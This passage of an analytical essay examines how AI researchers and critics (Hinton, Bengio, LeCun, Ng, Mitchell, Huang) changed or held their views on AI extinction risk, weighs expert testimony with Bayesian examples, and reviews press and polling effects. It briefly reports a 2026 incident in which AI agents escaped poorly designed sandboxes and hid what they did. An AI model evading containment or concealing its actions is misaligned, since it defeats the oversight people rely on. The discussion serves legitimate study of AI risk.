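Hofstadter's later statements complicate even his change of mind about capability. In July 2025 Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails, and he found nothing in the chatbots' writing that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". This is hard to reconcile with his reasoning two years earlier, which led from meaning to thinking to consciousness. He was judging text full of jargon about recursion, and he did not take back his fear of being overtaken. Still, the 2023 interview alone is not enough to establish his settled opinion.

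### Signatures and conversions

Aaronson's change came earlier and was milder. In a 2008 blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*, he argued that superintelligent machines within a century were less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that the prospect was no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, he announced that he would take a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He explained that he had long seen no way to make progress on the problem, because researchers had no experiments or theorems they could use to find out when they were wrong. Systems like GPT-3, he said, had given them something to study. This passes all three tests, but in March 2023 he published an essay called *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* His field is quantum computing, so he was also judging machine learning as a well-informed outsider.

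Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023 but did not present his signature as a change of mind. In January 2015 the BBC had quoted him on the possibility of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His reason was that people would be proactive about safety, and someone who believes this can consistently sign a call for precautions. The case of the security expert Bruce Schneier shows more clearly that signing did not always mean fearing extinction. He signed too, and within days wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

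The worry extended beyond North America and Britain to China. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, co-wrote the October 2023 position paper with Hinton and Bengio. Neither is known to have dismissed the danger earlier, so neither counts as a convert. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement, but he had already helped draft the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research into the risks of superintelligence.

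Zeng, like Stuart Russell, was already worried before 2023. Russell's concern predates even his 2019 book. He ended the first edition of his textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 partly because of this danger. More researchers came to share their concern in 2023, but counting Russell and Tegmark as converts would make that year's shift look much larger than it was.

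Surveys by the research group AI Impacts give some idea of how typical the famous cases were. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023, the group surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, receiving 738 and 2,778 responses. Respondents' combined estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Their timelines therefore shortened, as Hinton's and Bengio's had, but by less. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% in both surveys. That question had no deadline, so someone who expected the same machines 13 years sooner could still give the same answer. The surveys cannot show whether individuals changed their minds,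 since most of the respondents were different people, and only about one in six of those invited replied.

### LeCun's case

LeCun's disagreement starts from his view that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how the world works that predicts the results of actions. An animal or person with a world model can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best likely result. A language model picks a plausible next word, and LeCun thinks it learns too little about the physical world from text alone.

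In talks in 2023 he added a mathematical argument. Suppose that each word a model produces has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that it can never get back. The probability that an answer of n words is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 500-word answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix such models without redesigning them. The formula is right, but its assumptions are doubtful, because errors are not equally likely at every word and a model that notices a mistake can correct it a sentence later. The systems that Aaronson described in 2026 could not have existed if mistakes accumulated in this way.

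LeCun does not conclude from any of this that human-level AI is impossible. He expects it to come from a different kind of machine, which he described in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he thinks engineers will be able to make that machine safe by design. It would use its world model to predict the result of each possible plan and then choose the plan with the lowest total cost:

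total cost = task cost + guardrail costs.

The task cost measures how far the plan falls short of what the user asked for. The guardrail costs are penalties for harm. The designers build them in, and the machine cannot change them.

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a knife from a crowded kitchen. Running straight through has a task penalty of 1 because it is quick, but a guardrail penalty of 6 because somebody might get hurt, for a total of 7. Going round the edge has a task penalty of 4 and no guardrail penalty, so the robot goes that way. It has no desire to hurt anyone or reason to resent the guardrail.

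If the designers forgot about a toddler below the height of the robot's sensors, the guardrail cost of running straight through would be 0, the total would be 1, and the robot would run. Bengio had this difficulty in mind when he wrote about loopholes in safety rules. LeCun's design gives engineers a definite place to put the rules, which language models lack, but the engineers still have to write rules that cover situations nobody foresaw. He expects them to do this step by step, as they made aircraft safer. They did that partly by studying crashes, and Hinton and Bengio doubt that this method will work on a machine that could prevent people from correcting it.

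### Ng's number and Mitchell's doubts

Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, has dismissed the danger for longer than almost anyone. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026), Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century.

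If the risk is one in 10 million, the expected loss is 800 deaths in a hundred years, counting only the eight billion people now alive, and very few restrictions on AI would be justified. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is 400 million deaths. Ng and Bengio could therefore agree about how much caution a given risk deserves and still support opposite policies. However, there are no past cases from which to calculate either probability, and one in 10 million is a very confident estimate for a technology that had just surprised so many of its inventors.

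Ng also told the forum that large companies were hyping the fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors. He had made a similar claim in the press that October, and Hinton had pointed out on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which is hard to explain if big technology companies had invented it. Ng may still be right about some executives, but their motives do not settle whether the danger exists, because a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

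Mitchell's doubts are mainly about intelligence. At the time of the 2014 Google meeting, she thought machines with broad, human-like intelligence would not arrive within a century, though she wrote that hearing the engineers made her re-examine this. She thought Kurzweil's argument confused progress in hardware with progress in understanding intelligence, when only hardware was improving exponentially. Her objection is much weaker if AI can progress without that understanding, as Hinton came to believe. She dislikes being called an AI sceptic, since she works on AI and expects to learn a great deal from it.

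### The Munk Debate

The two sides met in public on 22 June 2023 in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Von Wendt (2023) summarises what each speaker said in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. His summary is more useful than his judgement of the debate, because he admits to being "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark.

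Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun thought it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a number. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio estimated the risk at 10% to 50%, and Bengio corrected him in the comments. That figure was the probability of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

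LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for different reasons. Mitchell argued that AI would remain below human level for a long time, that it had no will of its own, and that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but argued that people would build it to be docile, and that if criminals used AI, "the good guys" would have better AI. Anyone who comes to think human-level AI is near has to give up Mitchell's main argument but can keep LeCun's. In his 2024 essay, Bengio responded to LeCun's hope that good AI would defeat bad AI by arguing that attackers have a head start.

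Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. An early count showed 61% in favour and 39% against, which they later revised to 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

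A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reports that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. The swing would also have been three points if 13% had moved against the motion and 10% towards it. The number of people who answered the email is also unknown. With 500 replies, the margin of error on the final vote would have been about four points, larger than the swing. The safest reading is that about two-thirds of this audience thought AI an existential threat when they arrived, and roughly as many still did after an hour and a half with two of the most prominent critics of that view.

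### Disagreements of fact and of judgement

Much of the argument is about facts, although some of them will become known only when it is too late to act on them.

| Question | Hinton and Bengio | The unconvinced | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI match people? | Probably within 5 to 20 years of 2023 | LeCun: only after a new design; Mitchell: not for a long time | Waiting |
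| Can engineers keep such AI under control? | Nobody yet knows how | LeCun: yes, by building in guardrails | Tests on weaker systems, but only in part |
| Will defensive AI stop dangerous AI? | Not reliably | LeCun: yes | Experience with cyberattacks and disease, in part |
| Who has to prove their case? | Those who say it is safe | Those who want restrictions | Nothing; it is a judgement |

The last row explains why new evidence persuades so few of the participants. LeCun thinks the lack of a design for superhuman AI is a reason to wait, while Bengio thinks researchers should start looking for a safe design because finding one may take longer than building an unsafe one. Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does is also partly a judgement about which problems deserve attention first.

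### Where the unconvinced stood in 2026

None of them had changed their minds by the autumn of 2026. LeCun, who had left Meta to found AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The attack on Hugging Face that July, which Hinton considered a warning, did not worry him either. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments that should have contained the agents.

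LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped this attack. But his explanation does not account for why the agents hid what they did, and it is hard to reconcile with his own case for optimism. In 2019 he thought only someone "unbelievably stupid" would build a powerful machine without safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and those laboratories are building the most powerful machines.

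LeCun had shifted a little on AI's capabilities. In Seoul on 12 October he said that AI still only replayed the knowledge people had accumulated, but he now made an exception for mathematics and software development. Park (2026), reporting on the visit for the Korean news site iNews24, also quotes him as saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that no all-powerful system will appear overnight, because AI improves gradually in many fields. Mathematics and software are large exceptions, because AI systems are software and Bengio's fear of a sudden jump depends mainly on AI becoming good at AI research.

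Ng's wording had hardly changed either. In September he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them for publicity. He was responding to a wave of alarm that began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin reported that the posts that followed looked like imitation rather than the campaign Ng thought they were.

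Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, took a similar view in an interview with the French newspaper Libération. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one, and that letting such talk dominate public debate was harmful. He attributed the alarm largely to naive 25-year-olds at AI companies who had never done real engineering. That may describe some of the people who resigned in 2026, but it cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio are alarmed.

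Mitchell's position had become harder to classify. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means and that researchers do not yet know how to measure. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Her cautionary examples include a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A good test has to rule out such tricks, and many tests of AI do not. Poor tests can also hide abilities, as Hofstadter's questions about the Golden Gate Bridge did. If nobody can measure machine intelligence well, that is a reason to doubt both Hinton's claim that it will soon exceed people's and Mitchell's 2023 forecast that it would stay below the human level for a long time.

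## How much does an expert's change of mind prove?

Most people who heard Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023 could not check the technical arguments. They could only ask whether two such experts would have changed their minds without good reason. This treats an expert's change of mind as testimony, which is evidence of danger only if the expert would have been less likely to give it if the danger were small.

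Hinton and Bengio were credible in some ways because they spoke against their own life's work, and people rarely look for reasons to think their careers were a mistake. But they risked less by speaking out than a researcher at the start of a career would have. Hinton was 75 and had already sold a company to Google, and Bengio had a secure university post.

They also knew the technology firsthand and said what had surprised them, so other people could check parts of their story. Anyone could ask a chatbot to explain a new joke, and engineers routinely copy weights between networks. Outsiders had to take on trust the judgement that the same methods would lead to human-level AI and beyond. Someone who has followed the arguments and found them convincing should not then count Hinton's view as fully separate evidence, because the same arguments convinced him.

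A convert does not obviously deserve more trust than someone like Stuart Russell, who had been worried for decades. Converts were persuaded despite their earlier doubts, which suggests that the evidence was strong. But by their own account, they also misjudged the subject for most of their careers. ChatGPT surprised Hinton and Bengio partly because they had inaccurate expectations of how fast AI would progress, and being surprised does not guarantee that their new expectations are better.

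### Building and forecasting

Building neural networks and predicting what they will do to the world are different skills. Bengio admitted in his August 2023 essay that his profession's usual methods do not work for this question. AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion. Nobody can run such experiments on the next decade of technology and politics, and there are no statistics on machines smarter than people. Researchers have to reason more like social scientists, which few of them have practised.

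Bengio explained his colleagues' strong disagreement by noting that, in machine learning, several models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions where there is no data. He, Hinton and LeCun had seen the same networks and agreed about much of what those networks did, but they disagreed about machines that nobody had built. LeCun, who objected to the warnings, knows neural networks as well as his fellow laureates do, so expertise alone is not enough to settle who is right.

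News coverage also distorts the picture, because a reversal makes a better story than a steady opinion. Suppose that in one year five out of 100 senior researchers become much more worried about AI and five become much less worried. If journalists profile only the newly worried, readers will think the whole field is becoming alarmed, although its average opinion has not moved. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues the risk is high, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that quotes 11 prominent people in AI, all of whom signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A list like this shows that serious people are worried, but not how common the worry is.

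The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to that. According to the same web page, 48% of respondents in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, already gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. Hinton and Bengio therefore joined a large group of researchers who thought catastrophe was possible, though few of them had changed their own work because of it.

### Two witnesses or one?

Two experts who agree are more convincing than one only if they have reached their views at least partly independently. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability that advanced AI will prove catastrophic, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that Hinton is three times as likely to raise the alarm if AI will prove catastrophic as he is if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is

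new odds = old odds × P(testimony if catastrophic) / P(testimony if not).

Hinton's testimony triples the odds from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. If Bengio's testimony is just as strong and fully independent, it triples the odds again to 9 to 19, or about 32%. If Bengio would have repeated whatever Hinton said, the probability stays at 14%.

An equally credible expert who disagrees can be treated in the same way, by dividing the odds by three.

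| Testimony (all numbers illustrative) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Two converts, fully dependent | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two converts, partly dependent (the second multiplies the odds by 1.5) | 4.5 to 19 | 19% |
| Two converts, independent | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two independent converts and one dissenter | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two fully dependent converts and one dissenter | 1 to 19 | 5% |

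Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are only partly independent evidence. They separately concluded that advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had expected, but both were reacting to the same chatbots, which could have misled them both. Their views on the danger itself are less independent, since Bengio borrowed part of his argument from Hinton.

Long lists of signatures should be discounted much more heavily. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter on containing AI systems that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). If ten signatures each independently tripled the odds, they would raise a probability of 5% to 99.97%. That result is absurd, so most of the names on any such letter must add very little evidence beyond the first few. Unconvinced experts who repeat one another's arguments also add very little.

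LeCun's dissent may also deserve less than a full factor of three, because he had dismissed the danger for years and was expected to continue. An expected statement is weaker evidence than a surprising one, which is the best reason to give conversions some extra weight.

### The radiologists

Past forecasts are another way to judge an expert's testimony, and Hinton's most famous one went badly. In 2016 he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, were like a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists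 within five years, or ten at most.

Part of Hinton's forecast soon came true, in a narrow sense. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in the decade after the forecast, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

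Hinton had overlooked most of the reasons why a program that reads scans well might not replace radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures. America's public health insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be responsible if an AI system missed a tumour. AI tools also made scans cheaper and faster, which helped to increase demand for them, and radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Crossing the Finish Line* projects that the shortage of radiologists will stay about the same if nobody acts.

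In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. This is partly fair, since he had made a similar distinction in his 2018 interview with Ford. But his advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and it was wrong.

It would also have done harm if medical schools had followed it. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022 and 1,449 new training places in 2025. At about that rate, each year without new trainees would eventually have left the country with nearly 4% fewer radiologists during a shortage.

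Hinton's 2016 mistake about radiology matters for his larger warning because the reasoning has a similar gap. He went from what a program could do to what would happen to a profession, and skipped the laws, habits and incentives in between. His argument about loss of control goes from a machine's intelligence to its power over people, and institutions may get in the way there too. However, people in radiology kept the final decision because they chose to, and nothing was trying to take it from them, whereas Hinton fears systems that would have a reason to try.

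Geoffrey Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. His prediction about radiologists was too early, while language models could explain jokes long before he expected. These errors are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they do not show whether the dangers he fears will come later or sooner than he predicts.

### What "10 to 20%" means

When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he laughed and put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By December 2024 he had a narrower estimate. He told BBC Radio 4 that the chance of an AI apocalypse was "10% to 20%", ZME Science reported.

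News outlets have since applied that range to at least three different events. In 2025 TechSpot reported it as the chance that AI would eventually take control from humans. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave it as the chance of human extinction, and two weeks later Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, described it as the chance of societal collapse. These events can have different probabilities. If AI has a 15% chance of taking control, and half of such takeovers kill everyone, the chance of extinction from a takeover is 7.5%. The deadline is usually vague too, as in Constantin's "the coming decades".

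In 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, a remark that If Anyone Builds It also quotes. He explained that he did not usually say so because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he got 10 to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

He did not describe a formula, but a simple average gives an idea of how far he must have moved. If his own figure is 50% and the other people average 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, then giving his own view a weight w produces

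w × 50% + (1 − w) × 5%.

This equals 10% when w is one-ninth and 20% when w is one-third. On these assumptions, Hinton trusts his own judgement less than everyone else's combined. That is modest, and close to Bengio's advice in his August essay that people should combine all the views consistent with facts and logic, including those they disagree with.

Hinton adjusted his published range of 10 to 20% for what colleagues thought, so it is not an independent opinion. Anyone who averages it with a survey of researchers counts the researchers' views twice. The same could be true of Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20%, if he too adjusted for colleagues' views. Hinton's sample, "everybody I know," also gives his friends and former students more weight than strangers.

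If Anyone Builds It objects to all such figures for a different reason. One person may put the risk at 50% because they think nothing can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think governments could prevent it but won't. A government that saw only the two figures couldn't tell that these people disagree about whether it could prevent the catastrophe. A separate probability for each likely response would be more useful. Bengio partly did this in his FAQ by assuming that regulation stayed much as it was.

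Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his were a "wild guess", Scribner reported. On the BBC's *Newsnight* the next month, he said that 10% did not seem unreasonable, that it would be silly to say 1%, and that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *‘AI Godfather’ Hinton* (2026). But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%. His claim that nobody has the evidence to be confident of a tiny figure is easier to defend.

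### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked both Hinton and the 10 percent figure in September 2026. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he told the podcast host Ezra Klein, adding that the fact that it came from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific". He also said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," as Constantin reports. His main example of a wrong prediction was about radiology, according to Ifeng, and he accused the alarmists of frightening young people away from higher education.

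Huang is right that the estimate isn't based on any experiment or calculation, and Hinton says much the same. The estimate is also nearly impossible to test. If a catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to check it. Decades of safety would count only slightly against it, because a 10% risk of catastrophe means a 90% chance that none occurs.

However, the claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false. He was right about neural networks long before most of his field, and demand for Nvidia's chips depends on his having been right. Huang also concedes a point to Hinton when he discusses radiology. He told Klein's listeners, in effect, that forecasters should look at tasks and jobs separately, and in Ifeng's account he accepts that AI can analyse medical images better than people can.

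Huang asked for fewer predictions, but he also made one himself. In a CBS interview the same month, he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He may well be right about 2030, but he expressed more certainty in his forecast than Hinton did in his.

Hinton answered in The Guardian on 13 October that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He compared it to a bus that nobody would board if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed AI agents that learn to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

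Hinton's bus comparison shows why a rough number can still matter. A passenger does not need to know whether the risk of a crash is 5% or 20% to refuse to board. But a bus company could work out its crash rate from past journeys, and nobody can do that for superhuman AI. The passenger can also easily wait for the next bus, so the comparison works better for precautions that require little sacrifice than for those that require a lot.

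### Guilt, fame and money

Each side has also tried to dismiss the other's opinions by pointing to motives. Guilt is a weak explanation for Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind, because they had little reason to feel guilty unless they already believed that AI was dangerous. Fame is a better explanation, because the warnings made them famous to the public, when before they had been famous only among scientists. Bengio also now runs a non-profit, LawZero, whose purpose depends on the danger being real. Changing their minds in 2023 was against their interests, but changing back now would be too. As far as motives are concerned, their later warnings are therefore weaker evidence than their first ones.

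Critics have also said that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the product sound very powerful. Axios reported that many people saw a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" weeks before the company was due to sell shares. Huang said that those stirring up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he was talking about the leaders of AI companies, not Hinton. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, denied that it was a stunt. By his account, many executives and senior researchers sounded calm in the press but expressed fear in private, whereas a marketing campaign would require the opposite. This is one person's report of private conversations, but it bears directly on whether the fear is sincere.

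People who remain unconvinced have interests too. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world by selling chips to AI developers, so a slowdown would hurt Huang directly. LeCun has his own company to build. People can also be biased without a financial interest, as Bengio's admission of motivated reasoning about his own work shows. In the August essay, he asked people on both sides, including himself, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

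A motive can make testimony uninformative, but it cannot make it evidence for the opposite view. Suppose an executive who profits from alarm would warn of catastrophe with 90% probability if AI will prove catastrophic and 80% if it won't. The warning then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 1.125, raising the reader's probability from 5% to 5.6%. If the executive would give the same warning in either case, the probability stays at 5%. It also stays at 5% after reassurance from a chip seller who would offer it whatever the truth was.

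To show that a motive shaped someone's opinion, a critic would need further evidence, such as a view that changed when the person's interests did. Hinton and LeCun, the two best-known opponents, do not fit that pattern well. In 2015, Hinton doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, when Google was paying him and nobody was praising him for saying so. In 2019, when he worked for Meta, LeCun thought the fears were misplaced, and he still thought so in 2026, after he had left.

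## Did the warnings change public debate?

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in 2023. But ChatGPT, GPT-4, two open letters and Hinton's resignation all came within six months, so it is hard to tell how much of the alarm the scientists caused. The two letters were their most visible contributions that spring.

### The pause letter

In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard would have been very hard to meet because, according to the institute's letter, not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control"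 them.

Only part of the letter was about losing control of AI. It also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm.

Bengio signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute put his name first in its newsletter promoting it. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. After he left, he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). At the May conference he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. Google could not stop competing with Microsoft, in Brown's account, and countries were competing too. Hinton was also unsure that stopping was desirable. On 5 May he tweeted that AI's possible benefits were so great that people should keep developing it, but put "comparable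 resources" into making it safe.

Hinton was right that nobody would pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were in a "race to the bottom". Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, said in June that he had never thought anyone would agree to it and had just wanted to put his view on record. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but any effect it had was as publicity.

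### One sentence about extinction

The statement of 30 May was much shorter, at 22 words. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short because the signatories did not all agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. He had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" (quoted in CJR's *Q&A*, 2023).

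The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the aim as "common knowledge", meaning that worried researchers would know others shared their fears.

More than 350 people initially signed the May statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio head the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement required nothing of the three executives, whereas the pause letter, which none of them had signed, would have required them to stop their main work for half a year. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they were willing to give up, though it was unusual for executives to say that their own product might end humanity.

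### Did the converts' names matter?

Newspaper readers had met the idea that AI might end humanity well before 2023. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces it through about 200 articles in the British press since 2007. For most of that time the leading voices were outsiders to machine learning, such as Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk. Stuart Russell was an exception, having co-written a warning with Hawking and others in 2014. Nerlich lists Hinton as a "new player" in 2023. Critics could not dismiss his warnings, as they could an astronomer's, by saying he did not understand neural networks.

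The warnings drew journalists' attention. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven called the number of high-profile names "striking" and began his list with Hinton and Bengio. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the people who signed the pause letter, attributes the letter's fame to the credibility of its expert signatories. But the study also found that the public heard about only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, and almost nothing about the hundreds of researchers whom the organisers had recruited weeks earlier.

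A small experiment gives some idea of whether Hinton's name persuaded ordinary readers. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, divided 350 Americans into seven groups of 50 and showed each group a different article or video about AI risk. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. One group read a Fox News article about Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. About 30% of that group gave AI more prominence afterwards, compared with 48% of those who watched Russell on CNN. The Hinton article raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 4 percentage points. An essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk who is not a machine learning researcher, raised it by 11 points.

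Hinton may still have been persuasive, since a gap of 18 points could be due to chance with 50 people in a group, and participants trusted Fox News less than the other outlets. But there is no sign that the most eminent person had the greatest effect. The converts may have mattered more to editors and officials, who had to decide whether the subject was respectable, than to readers.

### What happened to press coverage

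The most detailed study of the press in these months is Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund's *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. A program labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

The sites published 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after it. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. The number of articles with danger language therefore rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377. Nearly all of that rise comes from the greater number of articles, since the increase in the share with danger language accounts for a factor of only about 1.2.

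The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of this increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats, the category closest to Hinton's warnings, roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

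Ryazanov and colleagues make no claim about causes. Their data also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they cover only a month of Hinton's campaign and almost none of the response to the statement.

A longer study, reported by The Independent, covered 9,380 newspaper articles that linked the apocalypse to nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. In 2023, for the first time, the articles mentioned AI more often than nuclear war. That is a striking change for a single year, but it shows only which disasters journalists mentioned in articles about the end of the world, a tiny part of the news.

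### What the polls can show

The Existential Risk Observatory was one of the few pollsters to ask the same question about extinction before and during the spring of 2023. The share of its participants who named AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement cannot explain this rise, because both came later. The pause letter and Hinton's CBS interview may have contributed, but the Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible.

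The figure kept rising, to 24% in one later round and 34% in another. These surveys are small and use Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer questions, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages. People also answer differently when they choose from a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities (2024), about 17% picked AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction, while 55% picked nuclear war and 38% climate change.

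The Pew Research Center uses better samples but asks a vaguer question, about the growing use of AI in daily life. In its *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities*, the share of Americans more concerned than excited had risen from 37% in 2021 to 50%. Nearly all the rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%, and it has hardly changed since.

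That jump coincides with the warnings, but also with the months when millions of people first used a chatbot, and people who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework. Weekly polls about extinction that spring could have shown whether concern jumped after 1 May or 30 May, but surveys several months apart cannot separate Hinton's effect from ChatGPT's. Even with weekly polls, the two effects would be hard to separate, because without the chatbots Hinton would not have given his warning and fewer people would have listened.

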